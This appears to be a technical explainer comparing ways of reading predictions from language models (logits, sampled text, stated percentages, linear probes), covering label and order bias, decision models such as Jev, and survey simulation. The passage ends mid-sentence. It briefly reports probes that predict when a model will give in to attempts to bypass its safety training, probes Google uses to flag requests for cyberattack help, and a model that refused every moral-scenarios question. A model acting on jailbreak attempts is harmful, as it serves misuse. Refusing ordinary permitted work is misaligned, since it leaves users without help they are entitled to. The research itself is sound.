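# Reading predictions from a language model's logits versus asking it for an answer

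## Four ways to get a prediction out of a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People also use these models to predict things like which film a viewer will watch next, how a population will answer a survey question, or a user's age. The obvious method is to ask the model in words and take its reply as the prediction. A researcher with the right access can also take a prediction from an earlier stage of the computation, using either the scores the model gives to every possible next word or the numbers it computes internally while processing the input. These predictions often disagree, even though they come from the same model and input. Which is more trustworthy depends on the task, and some only seem to disagree because they are answers to different questions.

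### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how the network turns each input token into a list of numbers, revises these lists through a series of layers, and projects the final result onto its vocabulary. This produces one raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Logits can be negative, and only the differences between them matter, so adding 5 to all of them would not affect any later step.

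A function with the name softmax converts logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Here x_k is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. The exponential makes all the values positive and keeps their order, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1.

A prompt might give a person's viewing history and ask for the genre of their next film in one word. If each genre is a single token and only three have any real chance, the logits might be 2.0 for drama, 1.6 for comedy and 0.2 for horror. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.22, which add up to 13.56, so the probabilities are about 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09. Changing the temperature changes these probabilities but never their order. Lowering it to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

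Getting from probabilities to text takes one more rule, the decoding method. The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write it as

ŷ_t = argmax_y p(y | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_(t−1))

where x is the prompt and the ŷ's are the tokens written so far. For longer answers this is a shortcut, since the best first token need not begin the most probable whole answer. On the film prompt greedy decoding names drama, and it names drama however often anyone asks. A viewer at 0.54 to 0.37 and a viewer at 0.99 to 0.01 get the same reply. Setting the temperature to 0 amounts to the same rule, although *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect word ratings from models, warns that commercial services are not perfectly repeatable even then.

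### What repeated asking recovers

The alternative to greedy decoding is sampling, which picks each token at random with a chance equal to its probability. A thousand runs of the film question at temperature 1 would produce roughly 545 replies of drama, 365 of comedy and 90 of horror. Keeling and Street note that, for one-token answers, the frequencies over independent trials converge on the output probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) treats token probabilities as a good approximation to the answer frequencies that many identical queries would produce.

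A logit readout is any method that takes the prediction from the model's output scores instead of its text. So when the prompt is the same and the answer is one token, a readout gives no information that asking the model many times wouldn't also give. It can still have advantages, but they are narrower than access to extra information.

One advantage of reading the logits is that it takes a single pass through the network and has no sampling error. If horror's probability is estimated at 9 per cent from a hundred replies, the standard error is about 3 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 820 replies. An option with a probability of one in a thousand would take a thousand replies on average to appear once.

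Another advantage is avoiding truncated decoding, which many services use to sample from a shortened list of tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p. With p at 0.9, the list contains only drama and comedy, whose probabilities add up to 0.91. Their sampled frequencies become 0.60 and 0.40, and horror never appears, no matter how many replies the researcher collects. Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1 and a p of 1 because other settings make the answers look more or less consistent than the model's own distribution.

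Finally, a readout can change the question. Some readouts ask a separate yes/no question about each candidate (likelihood-based probing), and others list all the candidates in one multiple-choice prompt (generative classification). Either may predict better than a free reply, but the improvement may come from the wording of the prompt. A fair comparison would also sample text answers to the new question.

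The equivalence fails if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the logits at the answer then depend on the reasoning in that particular reply. It also fails if the reply opens with a preliminary remark, because the logits at the first position are then for the remark, not the answer.

### Text, percentages, scores and activations

Direct generation lets the model write its answer and takes the text as the prediction. It requires only a chat window, and it leaves room for written reasoning, which a readout at the first token does not. But a single reply doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different answer.

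A researcher can ask the model to write a percentage for every option, which gives a stated distribution (many papers call it a "verbalized distribution"). The model generates the digits of "70%" from logits, like any other text, so another run may give 65% or 80%. Asking for percentages is also a different question from asking for a one-word answer, and the results sometimes differ drastically.

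Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, ran a pilot test with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public. They asked it where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would go, with 300 American airports as possible destinations. In 300 separate requests for a single destination at temperature 1, the model named only two airports, both in Chicago, and 97 per cent of the replies were O'Hare. When they asked for a probability distribution instead, the replies at the same temperature covered 34 airports. Because sampling at temperature 1 follows the probabilities given by the logits, the logits behind the single-destination prompt must have been about as lopsided as the picks, so reading them would not have recovered the other airports. Huang and colleagues were studying whether such distributions are reproducible, not whether they are accurate,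 so although 97 per cent for O'Hare is hard to believe as a traffic forecast, the pilot doesn't show how closely the 34-airport version matches real traffic.

In the basic logit readout, you list the candidate answers, look up the logit of each one's token, and apply softmax to those logits alone. This is harder when answers and tokens do not match one to one. Suppose that, after a yes/no question, the model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes", 0.20 to "No" and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that don't answer the question. The prediction is 0.50 if you count only "Yes", 0.60 if you add "yes", and 0.75 if you then divide by the total for all the yes and no tokens. Keeling and Street consider these three rules as measures of how confident a model is in a proposition, and they reject all three. They reject the last because some tokens express a definite attitude without affirming or denying the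 proposition ("perhaps" would be one). Someone who only wants an accurate forecast can be less strict, but should still know which rule produced the number.

When an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Equivalently, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), a benchmark of how well models adapt their replies to a user's history, scores four candidate replies this way, showing the model one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B did better under this scoring than when it saw all four and had to choose. The method favors short answers unless the score is corrected for length, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. It is also slow. Huang and colleagues estimated that a single distribution over their 300 airports would take 300 to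 900 passes through the network.

The last source lies further inside. While a model reads a text, every layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, its activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from them. To build one, a researcher runs the model on texts for which the property is known, such as messages from users of known age, stores the activations h from one layer, and fits a weight for each number in h plus an offset b. For a property with two values the usual form is logistic regression:

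P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the known labels, and the researcher then tests the probe on texts not used in training. With more than two classes, softmax(Wh + b) replaces the logistic function. Statisticians also call w·h + b a logit, but it is the probe's score, not one of the language model's scores for tokens.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the method in work on image recognition. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because a probe has its own adjustable parameters and never changes the model. Unlike a thermometer, however, a probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the model. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), describes a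 check for this. The researcher shuffles the labels at random, retrains the probe, and subtracts its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones. Linear probes tend to show a large difference. More complex probes can reach high accuracy on both, which suggests memorisation.

A probe that passes can still mislead, because information may sit in the activations without any effect on what the model writes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, treat probe accuracy as evidence that information is present and no more. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing from h the component that lies along w,

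h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checking whether the output changes. If the output does change, the model was probably relying on something in that direction. If it does not, the question stays open, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "probing"

The last two methods are both called probing, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean. Belinkov, like most researchers who study the inner workings of models, uses the word for training a classifier on activations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it for reading the logits of answer tokens in *SPECTRA*, whose first letters stand for "Softmax Probing". Their system predicts how a user's future choices will divide among categories of films, restaurants or videos. They first fine-tune the language model on records of user behaviour, but they do not train a classifier to read the logits.

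A logit readout shows what the model is disposed to output, so if the wrong answer scores higher, the text will be wrong too. A linear probe shows what an outside classifier can work out from the model's internal state, using labels the model may never have seen, and it can succeed where the model's own output fails. When the probe is a trained classifier rather than a logit readout, "probing shows that the model can tell" is therefore a much weaker claim about the model's output.

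The logit lens, a method in between, passes activations from an inner layer directly through the model's own final projection, skipping the remaining layers. This gives next-word probabilities from partway through the computation without any training. Even though no classifier is involved, the model's prediction still depends on which layer it is read from. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to predict how long people take to read each word. On one collection of stories, probabilities from the first two fifths of the layers improved the prediction of self-paced reading times more than three times as much as those from the last fifth. For a slower task on the same stories, in which readers choose between two possible next words, the late layers did far better.

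### What a readout can be right about

A claim that one method is more accurate than another means little unless we specify what the prediction should match. There are at least three possible targets. In the film example, the ground truth is the genre the viewer goes on to watch, the model's later behaviour is what it recommends later in the conversation, and its stated answer is the genre it names when asked.

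Zhang and colleagues score predictions against the actual shares of a user's later choices. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses probes on the activations from the prompt alone to predict whether the model will refuse, break the required format or give in to an attempt to bypass its safety training. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) predicts single tokens, such as the rhyme word at the end of a line the model has not yet begun.

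A readout can match one target perfectly and fail on another. Suppose a model treats every user as an adult. A readout that always returns "adult" predicts the model's behaviour perfectly. It captures the model's revealed belief, which is what its behaviour shows it to assume about the user. But it is wrong about every child, so it would look like a poor instrument if scored against real ages. The model's stated answer can differ from its revealed belief too, since a model can say it has no view of the user's age and still adjust its vocabulary to suit one.

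Measures of success also differ, and the common choice for comparing two whole distributions p and q is Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another), that of p from m and that of q from m, where m is the average of p and q. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms, or about 0.69 with natural ones. If greedy decoding is treated as a distribution with all its probability on drama, its divergence from the film probabilities is 0.28 with base-2 logarithms. The divergence between the two sets of airport predictions was 0.61. Some papers report the square root under a nearly identical name, so readers need to check which quantity each paper uses before comparing figures.

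For yes/no properties, papers usually report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked. Calibration is whether predictions given a probability of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Without the weights, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, a bin with a handful of cases would count as much as one with thousands. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For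 example, doubling the temperature halves the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits in every case, which leaves the AUC unchanged but may ruin the calibration.

### Cost and access

People often read scores or activations to save money rather than to gain accuracy. Google DeepMind, for example, wanted to detect when Gemini users ask for help with cyberattacks. Checking every prompt with a second language model could double the cost of the service. A probe avoids most of that cost because it reads activations that Gemini already computes to reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of its probes at less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model would cost for the same job.

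Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a written instruction to classify the prompt, had a slightly lower test error than the selected probe, 2.04 per cent against 2.64 per cent. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Combining the two, with only the doubtful prompts sent on to Flash, gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. The work contributed to probes that Google now runs on live Gemini traffic.

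However, the selected probe is not linear. A plain linear probe, which averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt, had an error of 6.18 per cent and missed 99 per cent of the attacks in very long prompts, where a short malicious request sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The savings also depend on the model already reading the text for another purpose. Someone who has to run a large model only to get its activations saves much less.

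Access is the harder limit, because activations are available only to people who can run the model themselves, meaning its developer or anyone with a copy of openly released weights. Scores are sometimes available through a company's programming interface, but Huang and colleagues note that most providers return the log-probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, so an unlikely candidate may have no score. Models that reason before they answer may return no scores at all. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another user, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off, but not when also requiring the answer in a fixed format. When a closed model returns no scores, an outsider can only ask it for an answer,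 once or repeatedly.

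## Scoring a fixed list of options: label preference, order and decision models

Generative classification compares the logits of the options' labels, such as A, B and C. But these logits also depend on each option's letter, its position in the list, and whether the model would have begun its reply with a letter.

### When the first token is not the answer

A chat model may open its reply with "Sure" or with a refusal instead of a label. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, each in ten option orders. They compared the option chosen in each written reply with the label that had the highest first-token probability. The two differed on 66.2 per cent of the questions for Llama-2-7B and 13.3 per cent for Llama-2-70B, which is ten times the size.

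Refusals account for part of the gap, and imitation of the prompt's example accounts for some of the rest. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C" under it, Llama-2-70B's top label was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when it was told to start with a letter. Its written answers varied more.

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, written answers were also more accurate than first-token answers. Llama-2-7B got 41.0 per cent right in writing and 34.9 per cent by first token. For one version of Mistral-7B, whose two answers differed on only a tenth of the questions, the gap was 0.4 points. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports better MMLU scores for text answers in general. The subject "moral scenarios" was an exception for Llama-2-7B, which refused every question, so answers could be read only from the logits.

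Much of this comes from reading the logits in the wrong place. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two failures. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not a label. In misinterpretation, it looks like a label but means something else, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is to write the start of the model's reply for it ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:") and read the logits that follow. This raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9 to 72.1 per cent, although a plain instruction in the prompt was enough to reach 70.2. Average gains over 14 benchmarks ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. On a test of moral decisions, however, prefilling lowered the older Gemma-7B's score from 77.5 to 64.3.

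Another quick check is to add up the probabilities of all the label tokens before rescaling them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, call this total the answer mass. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, they found an answer mass of 0.000 because their prompt stopped one marker short of where the answer begins, although the answers had looked plausible. The check can detect that probabilities were read at the wrong position, but it can't distinguish the label "A" from the article "A", since both count toward the total.

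### Favoured letters and favoured places

Even when the first token is the answer, an option's label can affect whether the model picks it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect in 20 models. One test moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. Llama-30B scored 53.1 per cent on the original questions, 68.2 per cent when the correct answer was always A and 41.2 per cent when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest with C (74.2 per cent) and lowest with D (60.9 per cent).

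Since A is also the first option, this doesn't show whether the letter or the position matters. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and then removed them and scored the options themselves. They measured bias by how much a model's success rate varied with the letter or position of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of that rate was 5.5 points with the usual prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of the model's bias came from the letters.

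The effect of an option's position was irregular, and in Llama-2-70B the bias grew slightly without letters. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, so it is not a good fix. Warning GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order (6.1) or letting it reason first (4.5) did not help much either.

A researcher can correct for a favoured letter by treating each label's observed probability as the product of the label's prior, which is the same whatever the question, and the model's estimate for the option behind it. Suppose a prompt lists A for drama, B for comedy and C for horror, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for one viewer. The averages over many viewers, used here as estimates of the priors, are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Dividing the viewer's probabilities by these averages gives 1.0, 1.6 and 0.4, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives 0.33,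 0.53 and 0.13. The prediction changes from drama to comedy.

Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the prior. Contextual calibration (2021) runs the model on a prompt with no content, such as "N/A" in place of the viewing history, and takes the resulting probabilities as the prior. Zheng and colleagues instead reorder the options on a small share of the questions, for example 5 per cent. Batch calibration uses the average over inputs the system has already scored, as in the example. None of these methods requires correct answers. But if half of the viewers really do go on to watch a drama, an average of 0.50 for A is not a bias, and batch calibration throws away true information by dividing by it.

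A favoured place needs no such estimate, because the researcher controls the order. Take a model whose logits are 0.7 for drama, 1.0 for comedy and 0 for horror, plus a bonus of 0.6 for whichever option comes first. Rotating the list puts every option in every place once:

| Order in the prompt | Drama | Comedy | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| drama, comedy, horror | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| comedy, horror, drama | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
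| horror, drama, comedy | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| average of the logarithms, rescaled | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The prediction is drama with the first order and comedy with the other two. In the last row, every option has had the bonus once, so the bonus cancels and the result is exactly what the logits would give without it. This works only if the bonus for a given position is the same for every option.

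### The AnyJev experiments

AnyJev, which a group mainly at Nokia released in October 2026, applies both corrections to open models without training them. Zhang and colleagues ran eleven models on two tasks, sorting messages to a bank by what the customer wants and sorting posts by newsgroup. Each task had 20 options and 300 items. Their main measure is the order-flip rate, the share of items on which reversing the option list changes the answer.

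With the plain readout, the proportion of answers that flipped was 0.33 on both tasks. Averaging over all 20 rotations cut it to 0.138 on the banking task and 0.183 on the newsgroups task. Average accuracy rose from 66.5 to 73.7 per cent on banking and from 60.9 to 66.8 per cent on newsgroups. Both measures improved for every model on both tasks.

Rotation improved accuracy less on shorter lists. On a yes/no task, it removed the flips completely but did not reliably improve accuracy. On a benchmark averaging 3.6 options per question, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

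Some answers still flip after averaging, which wouldn't happen if the bonus for a place were the same for every option. This is probably because the model processes each option together with those before it, so an option's neighbours matter as well as its place. When the team hid the options from one another, accuracy on an 18-option task fell from 63.3 per cent to 4.2 per cent, slightly below chance. The model has to compare the options to choose among them, so some dependence on order is hard to avoid.

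The label prior has a more mixed record. Used with the rotations, it added 1.5 points on the banking task and 0.7 on the newsgroups. But in a much larger test of 46,320 decisions, it lowered accuracy from 68.0 to 65.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 67.6 to about 65.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Uneven answer frequencies, as in the drama example, may explain the drop.

Neither correction fixes calibration. On the banking task, the two together lowered the calibration error only from 0.251 to 0.223, and reaching 0.088 required fitting a temperature on labelled examples. Rotation also multiplies the number of passes by the number of options. Stopping once one option is far enough ahead can reduce this, and with Qwen2.5-7B it took 10.6 of 18 rotations on average.

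### Preferring "no" or needing more evidence

In likelihood-based probing, where the researcher asks a yes/no question about each candidate, a model that leans towards "no" gives every candidate a low score. If the lean is equally strong for all of them, their ranking survives, but a cut-off such as 0.5 will reject too many. Signal detection theory separates the two aspects. With H as the share of true cases that get a "yes" and F as the share of false cases that do,

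d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the answers separate true from false cases, and the criterion c how reluctant the model is to answer "yes". A model with H = 0.84 and F = 0.50 and another with H = 0.50 and F = 0.16 both have a sensitivity of about 1. If half the cases are true, both are right 67 per cent of the time. But their criteria are −0.5 and +0.5, so the first should say "yes" less often and the second more often.

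Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 44 open models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, using 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores how much the tool helps, from −3 to 3, and the right answer is "yes" for any score above zero. The criterion here is the score at which a model says "yes" half the time. It was above zero in 18 of the 21 models for which the researchers could determine it, which means those 18 said "yes" too rarely.

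This could reflect a preference for the word "No" or a higher threshold for evidence. To separate the two, Dong and colleagues reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "No" meant using the tool. A preference b for the word raises the criterion in the usual wording and lowers it in the reversed one, while the evidence threshold t stays the same. The two measured criteria are therefore t + b and t − b. If they are 2 and −1, t is 0.5 and b is 1.5, and most of the apparent caution comes from the word. Of the 16 models that answered both versions, four showed this pattern, three of them versions of Qwen3.5. The other twelve were still cautious after adjusting for the word preference.

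### Decision models

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe opened early access to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The user sends a text and a question with fixed options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. The question can ask for one of several named options, a level on a scale, or the probability of a "yes". TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Many researchers now call such systems decision models.

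*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews the first 28 papers on these models and collects what is public about Jev. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. A question can have up to 255 options, and the probabilities come in steps of 0.01. TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward. TypeSafe says Jev is not a large language model, and outsiders cannot check how Jev arrives at its probabilities.

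Many of the open imitations are plain logit readouts, much like AnyJev. Tang and Zheng found no evidence that the new interface is more accurate than such a readout, but only five of the papers made the comparison. In one, a purpose-built output layer and the same model's ordinary logits both reached 76.1 per cent.

#### Accuracy and cost

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 set-ups on 10,938 questions from ten fields. Jev got 78.4 per cent right. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, got 80.9 per cent without reasoning, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B got 73.8 per cent without reasoning and 79.5 per cent with it. Decision models did best when the input contained the evidence. In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model scored three to six percentage points below the best generating model.

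The same team trained Qwen3.8-27B so that the logits of its first answer token give the distribution it would otherwise reach only after reasoning. Reading the answer from these logits scored 79.2 per cent in a single pass, so training gave the model most of the benefit of written reasoning without having to write it out.

Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, reran seven published political science studies with Jev, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, and compared the results with the judgments of people, mostly experts or trained coders:

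| Task and measure | Jev | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of tweets from 2021, accuracy | 89.0% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| Relevance of tweets from 2023, accuracy | 76.2% | 84.2% | 79.6% |
| Sentiment of tweets, correlation | 0.740 | 0.816 | 0.841 |
| Type of terrorist attack, accuracy | 71.5% | 70.9% | 68.0% |
| Pairs of survey answers, F1 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.782 |
| Economic position of manifestos, correlation | 0.97 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
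| Speeches on coal subsidies, correlation | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Left-right position from a party's name, correlation | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.755 |
| Democracy indicators from a country's name, correlation | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of the cases it reports that are real. When there was a text to read, Jev usually matched or trailed the other two. It did best on the last two tasks, where the models were given only a name. The expert scores for those tasks were public before the companies trained these models, so some of the agreement may come from memorized scores.

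At OpenAI's batch prices, for users who can wait up to a day, Luna cost less than Jev in six of the seven studies and 3 per cent more in the other. At the prices for immediate answers, Jev was cheaper in six. Jev's clear advantage was speed, as it took 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, compared with 0.75 to 1.04 for Luna.

#### Calibration

Whether Jev was better calibrated varied with the comparison and the kind of question. When Denney and DiGiuseppe asked each question once, Luna's token probabilities had a higher calibration error than Jev's on all eight tasks they compared. On the task of judging which of two parties was further right, 74 per cent of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18 per cent of Jev's. Qwen's token probabilities were about as well calibrated as Jev's overall, but better when comparing pairs and usually worse when labelling texts. Luna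 was better calibrated than Jev on the attack-type task, where Luna wrote its probabilities out as text.

Studies of other uses disagree in the same way. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), where models pick the better of two answers, a newer version of Jev has the lowest calibration error of any judge tested, 0.019. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compares models' relevance scores for search results with human judgments and finds that none of the models, including Jev, has calibrated probabilities.

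In one experiment closer to forecasting, Duan and colleagues wrote questions with four possible outcomes whose true probabilities can be calculated from numbers in the text. On the 100 simplest questions, the decision model Jev picked the most likely outcome every time, but gave it a probability of 89 per cent on average when the true figure was 36 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote out percentages without reasoning first, was far more accurate, with an error of less than 3 percentage points.

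This is compatible with Jev's low calibration error elsewhere. Most benchmark questions have one right answer that a good model can find, so a high probability for the top option is usually justified there, but not when the outcome itself is uncertain, such as which film someone will watch next.

#### Order, wording and framing

Jev also shows label preference, even though it writes no answer word. In a test that Tang and Zheng describe, researchers swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two written definitions, and Jev's AUC fell from 0.815 to 0.581.

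The order of the options can also change the answer. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, gave 1,700 exam questions to two versions of Jev in eight option orders. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent and varied by less than two points, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong. When the list was reversed, the newer version lost 113 correct answers and gained 120. Over the eight orders, 27 to 28 per cent of the initially correct answers became wrong at least once, against about 9 per cent when Song and colleagues repeated the original order eight times. Jev changed its choice on about 21 per cent of the questions with four options and about 70 per cent of those with 32, although the two groups contained different questions. Four of the six generating models kept more of their correct answers, but they could reason briefly before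 answering, so this doesn't show that generating text made the difference.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, collected 41,500 responses from Jev, 25,000 of them on a car-pricing task and the rest on reasoning puzzles and classic tests of human bias. In one of the bias tests, Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the well-known version and wrong in all 500 runs of a reworded one, with a reported confidence of about 95 per cent. Across 30 other scenarios, it was wrong 54 per cent of the time.

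Given two safety programmes, Jev picked the one that prevented more harm in 99.6 per cent of runs when that programme was listed second, but in 65.6 per cent when it was listed first. A car buyer's name and stated ethnicity had little effect on the recommended price. The averages for different groups were within about $20 of each other on a car of nearly $30,000.

Sometimes the probabilities moved but the choice stayed the same. Describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability of a risky option by an average of 34 percentage points, yet Jev still chose the safe option in 97 per cent of runs. Imperatrice and colleagues point out that such shifts matter for software that acts on a threshold. If a customer-service system handles requests automatically at 80 per cent or above and passes the rest to a person, a shift from 83 to 77 per cent sends the request to a person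 even though the top answer is the same.

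## Predicting survey answers: where stated percentages beat the logits

Researchers have begun using language models to predict how people will answer survey questions, for example to try out a questionnaire before paying human respondents. They describe a person or group to the model and add a multiple-choice question to estimate what share of people would choose each option. For models trained as assistants, the percentages the model writes out are usually much closer to the human answers than the probabilities computed from its logits, even though softmax already turns the logits into a distribution over the options.

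### Ways to get a distribution

The most common method is to read the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) add up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same option, so "Don", "donald" and "Tru" all count towards Donald Trump. They also test a variant that allows only tokens from valid options.

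Sequence likelihood, which scores a whole answer such as "A. Strongly agree", needs a correction for length. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, use perplexity for this, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

p_i = (1 / ppl_i) / Σ_j (1 / ppl_j)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, their product is 0.36 but their geometric mean is 0.6.

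Repeated sampling often misses the rarer answers if the samples are few. Shen and colleagues give the example of taking five samples at a temperature of 0.7 when one option has a probability of 10 per cent. If there is only one other option, the low temperature cuts that probability to about 4 per cent per sample, and all five samples miss the option 81 per cent of the time. To make fewer requests, a researcher can ask for many answers in one reply, such as a string of 30 letters, but this is not equivalent to reading the logits of a single answer because each letter depends on the ones before it.

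In restricted generation, the model writes its answer in a fixed format while software blocks any token that would break the format or name an invalid option. This gives one choice and no probabilities. The last method is to ask the model to state a distribution over the options.

Most of the studies below measure error by total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

This is the share of people who would have to switch options to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here is an invented example:

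| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Sharp prediction | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 0.40 |
| Flat prediction | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 0.10 |

The sharp prediction ranks all four options correctly, but its error is twice that of giving each option an equal share, which requires no knowledge. The flat prediction has the smallest error, even though it doesn't show which of the top two answers is more common.

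### Describing a population and sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that models can describe a distribution more accurately than they can sample from it. In a simple test, they told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate one flip. The probabilities it gave the tokens "H" and "T" were far from the coin's bias. The model did much better when it wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probabilities.

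They then tested models on American opinion polls, on surveys from many countries, and on a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The models had to predict the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. These are the average errors:

| Model | Stated distribution | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
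|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Predicting equal shares for every option gave an error of 0.363, and the unadjusted token probabilities of all three models did worse. Flattening the probabilities by temperature scaling removed about half of GPT-4's error, so overconfidence caused much of that error. Temperature scaling hardly helped Llama-3-70B.

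Sampled answers have larger errors than stated percentages partly because 30 answers can't reproduce exact shares. Even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have an average error of 0.115. Stated distributions and token probabilities don't have this limitation, but token probabilities still have the largest errors.

Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how each group would answer. On the two American datasets, the human estimates had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. Meister and colleagues did not find this very encouraging, since people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think. Other researchers have still adopted stated distributions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), for example, uses them because of this result.

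### SimBench

A much broader comparison came in October 2025 from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. It scores a prediction by how much of the error of equal shares it removes:

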